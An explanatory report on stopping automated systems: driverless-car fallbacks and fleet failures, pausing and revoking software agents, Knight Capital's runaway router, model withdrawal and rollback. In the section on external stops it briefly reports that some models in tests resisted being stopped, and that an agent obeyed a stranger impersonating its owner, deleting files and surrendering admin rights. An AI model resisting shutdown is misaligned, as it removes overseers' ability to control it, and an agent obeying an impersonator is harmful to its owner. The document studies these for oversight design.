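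Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the general point that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that companies approve a plan in advance for how a robot should break off each action, then withdraw permission at random moments to test whether the robot follows it. For a humanoid, those moments should include times when it has one foot in the air and a full bin above its head.

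## Bringing a driverless vehicle to a safe stop

A driverless car may stop in the path of a lorry or an ambulance. With nobody in the driver's seat to take over, the software has to choose where to stop, often using the same sensors and maps that have just caused the problem.

When a driverless vehicle cannot continue its trip, its goal is to reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary of automated driving published by the engineering society SAE. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is too strong, because the risk in this condition does not have to be the lowest available. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE to add to the definition a minimum requirement that a stop must meet to count.

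### Where a vehicle may drive and what makes it stop

Developers design a driverless vehicle for particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain, and the geographical part is its operating area. Regulators can set further limits when they approve a service, but don't always. In August 2023 California let the robotaxi company Waymo start a commercial driverless service in San Francisco with no limits on area, hours or fleet size. The city asked the state to put that decision on hold.

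A vehicle abandons its trip and starts a fallback when it meets conditions it wasn't designed for, when a component fails, after some collisions, or when it needs help and cannot get it. For example, if remote staff do not respond, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a company letter to US Senator Edward Markey. Conditions can also change while a vehicle is inside its operating area, as when a power cut shuts down the traffic lights and perhaps the mobile network.

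The fallback can end in three ways, and each is sometimes wrong.

| Outcome | When it makes sense | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The car can no longer steer or see reliably | Traffic behind is fast, or an ambulance needs the lane |
| Pull over | The kerb or shoulder is free and the car can still steer | Somebody is under or beside the car |
| Continue to a safer place | The car is in a tunnel or on a railway crossing | The fault affects the driving itself |

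Stopping in the lane relies on every driver behind the vehicle reacting in time. A driver following at 50 mph who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² travels about 75 metres before stopping. If the stationary car is 50 metres past a bend that hides it, that driver will hit it or have to swerve.

A car that keeps driving stays exposed to whatever it has misjudged. If it drives another two kilometres at 30 mph with a failing sensor, it spends two and a half more minutes in traffic. A car with no fault can also be wrong to keep going. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Nobody was hurt, but it would clearly have been better for the car to stop before it reached the firework.

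### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

In October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco further injured a pedestrian by pulling over, which looks like the best compromise of the three options. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had no passengers. Koopman reconstructed the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by engineers.

| Seconds from the car's impact | What happened |
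|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead against the signal, while the car is accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software labels this a side impact |
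| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car also contributed to the first collision. Its software predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, so the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan but did not predict that the Nissan would hit her. According to the engineers, the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

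The car pulled over because its software misclassified a run-over as a side impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether the car pulled over or stayed put depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found two other errors behind the decision: the software did not detect where the woman was, and it had the car's own position wrong.

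The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified them as a person. The car eventually slowed because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Another driver started the accident, but the dragging came entirely from a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to reduce risk. The safety of such a manoeuvre depends on how accurately the car has identified what just happened, and it is likely to be least accurate straight after a collision. In this case the car's body partly blocked its laser sensors' view of the area where the woman was.

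Koopman concludes that the car should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves again, and should wait briefly for remote staff to connect. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected within five seconds. Even a half-minute wait would have added little danger on that street, where the speed limit was 25 mph. Waiting that long would be more dangerous on a motorway, so the right delay depends on the road.

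The public had criticised Cruise for cars that stood still and blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that this encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed the collision, according to the company's letter to Markey. That may be safe if the cars first check for someone underneath, but the letter doesn't describe such a check.

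Cruise updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Cruise estimated that the old version could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. A fleet driving that much with Cruise's old software could cause such a collision once every two and a half to 25 weeks.

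### Remote assistance and remote driving

The remote assistance staff, whom the Cruise car did not wait for, give a vehicle advice or confirmation from a distance while it continues to steer itself. In remote driving, a distant person steers, accelerates and brakes.

A Waymo car sends a request for help when it meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no clear way around it. The system passes the request to an available human assistant with the right training, who looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can reject it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant then becomes available to other cars. Often the car resolves the question before anyone replies.

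This arrangement needs few people, whereas a remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

Remote assistance also tolerates delay better than remote driving, because the car handles emergency braking itself. The delay between Waymo's cars and its assistants abroad is typically 250 milliseconds each way. If one of those assistants were steering a car at 25 mph, the car would travel about 5.6 metres between an event and the assistant's correction, not counting reaction time.

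Some companies allow limited remote driving of stuck cars. Tesla's operators can take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

A car that can reject a remote assistant's advice may still follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation into a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies the office questioned declined to disclose how often their staff intervene.

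The opposite error is also possible. Smith raises the case of a car that rejects every suggestion its assistants can offer, which makes it less controllable than it appears.

### The San Francisco blackout

Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

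Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of the outage. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed some answers. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and ordered the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

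The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but this time they created a hazard for the city. A car waiting at a junction for an answer has in effect stopped in its lane, even if its software has never started a fallback. According to Smith, a car that simply pauses in live traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, which still relies on a person to take over, rather than Level 4.

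SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The authority also counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That exceeds the usual estimate for the entire local fleet, so the figure may include cars that stalled more than once.

Emergency staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its first-responder hotline 31 times and waited up to 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters the cars left the road after a personal call to Waymo's chief executive. Waymo could therefore order its whole fleet to park, but it seems to have been slow to do so.

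Outside experts first suspected that the mobile network had failed and the cars had lost their connections. Waymo's explanation suggests that the backlog was the cause, though lost connections may also have contributed. The company has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't check how much of the trouble the backlog caused.

Smith mainly criticizes the design of the fleet as a whole. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the system treats each car as independent, an assistant may answer the third car in a line, which still can't move because the first is waiting. To get the line moving, a person or program has to work out which car to free first.

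### How a queue of waiting cars builds up

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose 1,000 cars share 25 remote assistants, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 50 a minute in total. On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every half hour. The assistants can easily handle the resulting 33 requests a minute.

In a blackout, each moving car sends the staff a request once every ten minutes. The staff receive 100 requests a minute but can still answer only 50, so the backlog initially grows by 50 cars a minute. After five minutes, about 200 cars are stopped.

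The growth then slows, because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. The backlog levels off at 500 cars, when the 500 cars still moving send 50 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer. Half the fleet is then standing still, and the wait for a reply has risen from seconds to ten minutes, although demand has only tripled. If each moving car then goes back to asking every half hour, the staff need another 21 minutes to clear the backlog.

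A deployer can reduce the number of requests or increase the number of answers:

| Remedy | Type | Requests per minute | Answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 50 |
| Tell the whole fleet how to treat dark signals, removing 80% of requests | Less demand | 20 | 50 |
| Take half the cars off the road | Less demand | 50 | 50 |
| Double the staff | More capacity | 100 | 100 |
| Cut the time per answer from 30 to 20 seconds | More capacity | 100 | 75 |

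Either parking half the cars or doubling the staff would leave no spare capacity, so a random burst of requests would still cause delays. Answering faster helps, but the backlog still grows. Sending one message to the whole fleet works best because it answers the same question for every car at once.

Waymo chose this remedy. A manager explained at a city hearing, covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that the company can now tell its cars about a regional outage so that they don't need to contact an assistant at each dark traffic light. The cars therefore lose a second opinion at junctions where the company once thought they needed one, and a wrong instruction would affect the whole fleet.

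Zoox, an Amazon company, says it monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer cars available, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Extra staff help in emergencies that no written instructions cover, but a company has to pay them even on days when nothing happens. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

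Waymo has also promised a triage system, which ranks problems by urgency. Triage doesn't change either column of the table, but it can make each answer more useful. If one car is blocking nine others, answering its request first may free all ten.

### When standing still stops being safe

San Francisco's next large robotaxi jam had a different cause, so instructions about dark traffic lights were of little use. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in and around the Presidio, a park near the Golden Gate Bridge, as crowds left a fireworks display at the bridge, which was closed to traffic. Many people lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get help, and that there would be too few assistants anyway if 100 cars got stuck together.

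Some of the cars then ran out of power and stopped in the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Company staff and the fire department needed several hours to get into the jam and clear it, and tow trucks had to remove some of the stranded cars.

An electric car uses little energy while stopped, but a driverless one has to keep its computers and sensors running, and perhaps its air conditioning. If these draw 3 kilowatts and the battery has 6 kilowatt-hours left, the car can wait for two hours. After that it can't move, even if the road clears and an assistant answers.

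A stop in a traffic lane that will end with a flat battery is therefore not a safe state in the ISO/IEC sense, even while the battery still has charge. Once the battery is flat, the car is out of control. A deployer needs to treat a stop in traffic as temporary. It could send cars with little charge away before the crowd leaves, or avoid sending them to the area. Waiting until a stopped car's battery runs low is too late, because by then the car cannot get out of the traffic.

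### The fleet failure in Wuhan

The largest comparable failure outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had more than 1,000 cars in the city, and its cars began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). GDN Online reports that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. If so, roughly a tenth of the city fleet stopped although nothing was wrong with the roads.

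Stopping in the lane was the wrong outcome for some passengers in Wuhan. One man was stuck for nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road with lorries speeding past on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Each time he tried to call for help from the car's screen, the call disconnected. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to get out into the traffic. There were minor collisions, though the police reported no injuries.

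The police blamed a system failure. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, reports that the cars stopped where they were because losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers triggered their minimal-risk strategy. This explanation remains unconfirmed, because Baidu had not published a cause or described its repairs by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

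If this explanation is right, one shared fault in Wuhan started the same fallback in every affected car, and extra remote assistants could not have helped because the link to the cars was broken. More staff would have reduced the delay in San Francisco in December, when individual requests from the cars overloaded the assistants. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that the designers of the safe stop may not have allowed for its effect on traffic when many cars used it at once.

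The service returned in August after about four months, but only in some outer districts with simpler roads. A smaller operating area limits the harm if the cars stop again, although it doesn't make them less likely to stop.

China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that would require a vehicle to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The cars in Wuhan arguably did respond by themselves when they stopped, so how much the rule would change depends on whether regulators accept a stop in the middle of a ring road as reasonable. Smith's proposed floor is meant to settle that question.

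## Stopping software agents

A stopped software agent may leave work running on other companies' computers. For example, ending an accounts agent's program does not cancel payments it has queued at a bank, a job it has scheduled for midnight or work it has passed to a helper agent.

"Switching off" an agent can mean six different acts:

| Act | Who can do it | How fast it works | What may keep running |
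|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | User or deployer | Usually after the current step | Actions already under way, scheduled jobs |
| Narrow its permissions | Deployer, or the owner of a service it uses | At the next action the service checks | Everything still permitted |
| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued them | At once, or only when they expire | Requests already accepted, separately issued credentials |
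| End its process | Whoever runs the computer | Usually within seconds | Queues, scheduled jobs, helper agents elsewhere |
| Cut its network access | Whoever runs the computer or network | Usually within seconds | Local work, requests already sent |
| Withdraw the model | Developer, or the company hosting the model | Hours, in one recent case | The agent's program, credentials and jobs |

Users often have few of these options. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that work without supervision had none. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Some agents may have an undocumented way to stop them, but a customer is unlikely to find it during an accident.

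No single company can do everything in the table either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the developer, the deployer and the operator of the servers or networks can each stop only a part. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and the models found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. Incidents in which an agent could have been stopped usually lacked the technical means to do so, not the legal authority. These figures are rough because public incident reports often leave out how a system was stopped.

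### Work that outlives the agent

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an operator can take all the right steps to stop an agent and still be wrong about whether it has stopped. The agent makes a reservation with a provider and queues a message asking another program to complete it. The operator then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the other program still completes the reservation.

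Deleting that program could also do harm, because it may be doing legitimate work for somebody else. Zhu and Wang instead retire the original permission and make every service that could still act on it refuse. They also account for each message in transit. The result is "stopped", "still running" or "unknown", and a lack of response never counts as "stopped".

In their small test suite, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only retired the permission. The action failed when the receiving service also refused it. The method therefore depends on the services an agent uses. If a service offers no way to check, block or expire a request, the operator can't confirm that the agent's work there has ended. A deployer can at least list in advance every queue, schedule, helper agent and credential that an agent can create, so staff know where to look.

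### Pauses that let actions through

Even a pause function may fail to pause an agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Khan replaced the model with simple test programs, so any failure came from the framework.

Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it. In all five, if the agent started two actions in the same step and one was waiting for approval, the other went ahead, so clicking "reject" came too late to stop it. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 that were due later did. On every framework, some kinds of action could also finish after the software had reported the run as cancelled.

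How often this causes trouble depends on the model and the task. An action got through in 215 of 1,200 runs with four live models, on three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the fault. The share ranged from 0% for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the fault rarely appeared. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, it started both at once in all 500 runs.

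Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. In the same 1,200 runs, it blocked every action it was meant to block and added about a millisecond to each change. It can't stop actions that bypass it, so the deployer must also close every other route to the outside world.

### Five ways to interrupt an agent

An operator who suspects a fault may not want to stop the agent completely. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which one component evaluates each of the agent's steps, and four others enforce its decisions on the network, identities, devices and data. The first component can choose from six ways to interrupt the agent. One is rollback, which reverses earlier actions. The table shows how the other five would apply to an agent that is about to refund $900.

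| Interruption | What happens | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a condition is met or a timer runs out | It waits while the system rechecks its authority |
| Escalate | A person or a more authorised agent decides | A manager approves or rejects the refund |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | It can now refund only this customer |
| Modify | The system rewrites the action before it takes effect | The refund becomes $100 |
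| Defer | The action waits for a condition, and the system decides again if a deadline passes | The refund waits until the returned goods arrive |

Pausing and deferring are similar, but a paused agent resumes when the timer runs out, whereas a deferred action gets a new decision. During an accident, a pause with a timer is risky because the agent will restart by itself even if the staff are still busy.

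Tallam claims that the six types cover every decision needed to govern an agent at work, but describes the argument as structural and not a formal proof. Some controls that seem to be missing do fit the six types. For example, slowing an agent to one action a minute is a series of deferrals, and removing all its permissions is the extreme case of narrowing.

Tallam treats refusing an action outright as a pause that never ends. For a single refund, the distinction makes no difference, since the money stays where it is. It matters for a whole agent, because a paused process keeps its memory, may keep its credentials, and somebody can resume it by mistake. The list doesn't include ending the process. It also omits withdrawing or replacing the model, because the design governs an agent's actions and not the model behind them.

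The set therefore looks nearly complete for judging one proposed action, but not for shutting down an agent. Tallam states that the system can use any of the six interruptions throughout the agent's work, but the accompanying checklist omits deferral at the point where the agent fills in the details of an action. Tallam's trial version of the judging component decides within microseconds, but nobody has yet tested the full design on live agents.

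### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Unlike ending processes, revoking credentials doesn't require the operator to find every helper agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including the helpers'. This works only once the services that accept the credentials receive notice of the revocation.

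Many services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the issuer, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If an agent acts twice a second and the operator revokes its 15-minute token just after issue, the agent can perform another 1,800 actions (15 × 60 × 2). If the operator revokes the token at a random moment in its life, the average is 900.

Revoking an agent's access is harder when the agent has delegated its authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation a largely unsolved problem for tokens that agents can restrict and pass on without contacting the issuer. The issuer may not know that the derived tokens exist.

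The alternatives all move work to the server that issues or checks the tokens. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each acting twice a second:

| Method | Most actions per agent after revocation | Requests to the server per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, expiry check only | 1,800 | 11 |
| 5-minute token, expiry check only | 600 | 33 |
| Token valid for 100 actions | 100 | 200 |
| 15-minute token, with a warning that takes 2 seconds | 4, if the warning arrives | 11, plus the warnings |
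| Check with the server at every action | Almost none | 20,000 |

Checking every action stops the agent fastest, but each action has to wait for the check. If a check takes 20 milliseconds, an agent acting twice a second spends 4% of its time waiting. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra delay as acceptable in most cases. If the server that answers the checks goes down, the services must either refuse every agent, which halts legitimate work, or accept every token, including revoked ones.

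The warning in the table is a message that the issuer sends to the services as soon as it withdraws access. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a standard for such messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol. These messages avoid both the long wait and the constant checks, but a service that misses one will keep accepting the token until it expires. Short-lived tokens are therefore still useful as a backup.

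A limit on the number of actions suits fast agents better than a time limit, because the agent can't do more harm by working faster. But if the agent uses the same token at several services, the services have to keep a shared count, which involves much of the same overhead as a central check.

For an agent that only reads public web pages, an access token that expires after five minutes is probably enough. If an agent can move money or delete records, it is worth checking its authorization before each of those actions, which are usually a small share of its work. None of these methods can recall a request that a service has already accepted.

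Operators who revoke an agent's credential should keep its record, so that investigators can still see what the agent did with the credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states for this reason.

### Why the stop must lie outside the agent

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but this can fail for ordinary reasons. An agent waiting for a ten-minute software build may not read a new message until the build ends, or the program that passes messages to the model may have frozen. In tests, some models have also resisted being stopped, although Perez notes that these situations were artificial and don't show how common such behaviour is in practice.

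An external stop works in all these cases because a model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into an e-mail, a payment or a deleted file. If the operator revokes the credential or cuts the connection, the action fails whatever the model writes. The stop has to use an account that the agent can't change, since an agent with administrator rights might disable it by accident while repairing something else.

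An agent can also stop too readily. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. An external stop therefore needs its own check on who is giving the order. That check must be quick, or the person on duty will lose the time the stop was meant to save.

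### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented example of automated software without a working stop comes from Knight Capital, and it predates today's agents. Knight was a US stockbroker whose trades made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

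Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

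| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m. | The system sends staff 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without counting what it has already bought or sold |
| Around the opening | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading |
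| In one attempted repair | They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, and Power Peg starts running there too |

The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $170,000 per second. If the loss had built up steadily, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million.

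Once the market had opened, Knight's main problem was stopping the router rather than noticing the fault. The firm had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to diagnose the fault while the firm was still losing money. They attempted a repair, assuming that the new code was the cause, but that code was keeping the old feature switched off. Disconnecting all eight servers would have stopped the router whatever the cause.

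An automatic stop could have been even faster. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected it to the router. Knight built up positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second. At a steady pace, it would have passed the limit within a second, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

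### Automatic trading halts

Stock exchanges automate some decisions to stop trading. Under rules in force since 2013, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold triggered halts on four days in March 2020.

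A separate rule for individual stocks sets a price band around each stock's average price over the past five minutes, often 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

These halts have three features that Knight's router lacked. The exchange sets the threshold in advance, so nobody has to decide under pressure, and it enforces the halt whatever a broker's software sends. The first halts are also short, and traders know when they will end, so a false alarm does less harm.

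But the exchanges pause trading based on prices, and a faulty program can lose a large sum without moving prices much. The SEC found price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks that Knight traded. A pause in one stock also would not have stopped the router from trading the others. The market-wide halt would have helped even less, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts.

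A service can apply the equivalent of the exchange's halt to agents by refusing further requests after, say, 100 deletions in a minute, whichever customer's agent sends them. This protects against deployers who have set no limits of their own. The deployer still needs to limit its own agent's total changes, because an agent that deletes ten records at each of 20 services would not trigger a halt at any of them.

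### Withdrawing a model, and models nobody can withdraw

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop every agent that depends on it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

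The withdrawal was complete less than five hours after the written order, although officials had been pressing the company since that morning. Customers lost access to the models regardless of what they were using them for. Anthropic disputed that the models posed the danger the government described. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that global access had returned.

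Withdrawing a model leaves the agent's process, credentials and scheduled jobs in place. Some agents let users switch to another company's model. If the deployer has set up an automatic switch, the agent may be working again within seconds, possibly with the same bad instructions.

The developer has no such power over an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer can take down the download page, publish a corrected version or change the licence for new users, but none of this disables the copies people already have. Fable 5 returned with a new filter against the technique that had worried the government. A developer can't force a filter onto a copy running on somebody else's computer, and whoever runs the copy can remove any filter that came with it.

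Other ways to stop an agent built on such a model still work. Its deployer can end the process, a hosting company can shut down the server, and a bank can refuse the agent's credentials. Each can stop only the agents within its reach. If a copy is running offline on a private computer, only the computer's owner can stop it.

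## Undoing what a system has done

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and how much people can undo depends on the action. Staff can fully restore an edited file from a saved copy. They can't erase a payment, but the money can be returned. Nobody can undo an injury or the disclosure of a medical record to a stranger.

### Sorting actions by whether people can undo them

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course during a task, sorts actions into four classes. The table adds a rule that a deployer might apply to each class.

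| Class | Example | Rule for an unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a calendar | Allow |
| Reversible: an exact inverse exists | Editing a file that has a saved copy | Allow once the copy exists |
| Compensable: a new action makes the result acceptable | Paying a supplier | Allow up to a spending limit |
| Irreversible: no remedy exists, or it costs too much | E-mailing out a medical record | Ask a person first, or withhold the tool |

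The new action in the third class is a compensating action, which cancels the effect of an earlier action that can't be erased. For example, a refund compensates for a payment.

The sorting lets a deployer spend its reviewers' time where mistakes are expensive. Reviewing an action pays if:

**chance of an error × cost of the error × share of errors the reviewer catches > cost of the review**

Suppose a review costs $0.50 in staff time. If 1% of an agent's orders are wrong and cancelling one costs $15, even a perfect reviewer saves only $0.15 per order, so the agent may as well order without review. If one outgoing file in 10,000 contains a secret whose leak would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $5 per file. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the leaks, the rate at which the paid testers refused dangerous commands, would save $0.68 per file, which is still more than the review costs.

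*Revisable by Design* measures a task's flexibility from the agent's tools, so a deployer can know it before the agent starts. That seems too simple, because the same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. A hotel booking may be free to cancel until Friday evening and cost the full price afterwards, and a deleted file can be recovered only if the backup works.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a common label for agents' actions that covers such assumptions about the deployment. It also treats disclosure separately from reversibility. A web search changes no records, but if the query contains a patient's name, the search company now has it. The harm from a disclosure can sometimes still be limited. A company can't take back a leaked password, but it can change the password so that the leaked one no longer works.

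Labels also have to come from a reliable source. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* points out that the protocol's specification warns deployers not to trust these labels unless they trust the source.

A deployer can sometimes move an action into a safer class by delaying it. If outgoing e-mails are held for ten minutes, staff can cancel them during that time. Railway's hold on deletions works the same way.

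Patil and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *GoEX* (2024), a design for software that carries out a language model's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action. Their design therefore lets the model act first and lets the user undo what it did. When an action cannot be undone, the design limits the possible damage in advance.

### Rolling back step by step

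Rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, is the sixth way to interrupt an agent in Tallam's design. For an agent that acts on the outside world, rollback must include compensating actions, which counteract the effects of earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) traces compensating actions to the Saga pattern, a database method that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987.

Take a travel agency whose agent should book a client's flight for 12 May but books 12 June. It reserves an $800 seat, charges the client's card and e-mails the client the itinerary. A rollback then has six steps:

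1. Save a checkpoint. At 10:00, before the agent starts, the software copies the client's file, the calendar and the agent's notes.
2. Record each later action. The log holds the booking reference, the card transaction number and the e-mail, each with its compensating action.
3. Stop. At 10:05 an employee notices the wrong month, halts the agent and looks for queued work.
4. Carry out the compensating actions in reverse order.
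5. Restore the checkpoint, but keep the log.
6. Verify. The employee checks with the airline and the card company, because the agency's log shows only what the agency requested.

| Order of undoing | Action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| First | Send the client a correction | The client has read the wrong date and may have acted on it |
| Second | Refund $800 to the card | Two entries on the statement, and a wait of a few days for the money |
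| Third | Cancel the seat | A $75 cancellation fee, which the agency pays |
| Last | Restore the file, calendar and notes | Nothing |

The order is reversed because later actions tend to depend on earlier ones. For example, the card company may need a valid booking to refund against. Reversing the order here also means the correction goes out first, which is useful because a client who believes the itinerary might book a hotel for June. The correction shouldn't say that the airline has cancelled the seat, since that step could still fail.

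The agency can calculate the costs left by the refund and the cancellation, but nobody can undo the remaining effects of the e-mail. If the agency had made the agent hold the e-mail until an employee checked the date, the whole mistake would have cost $75.

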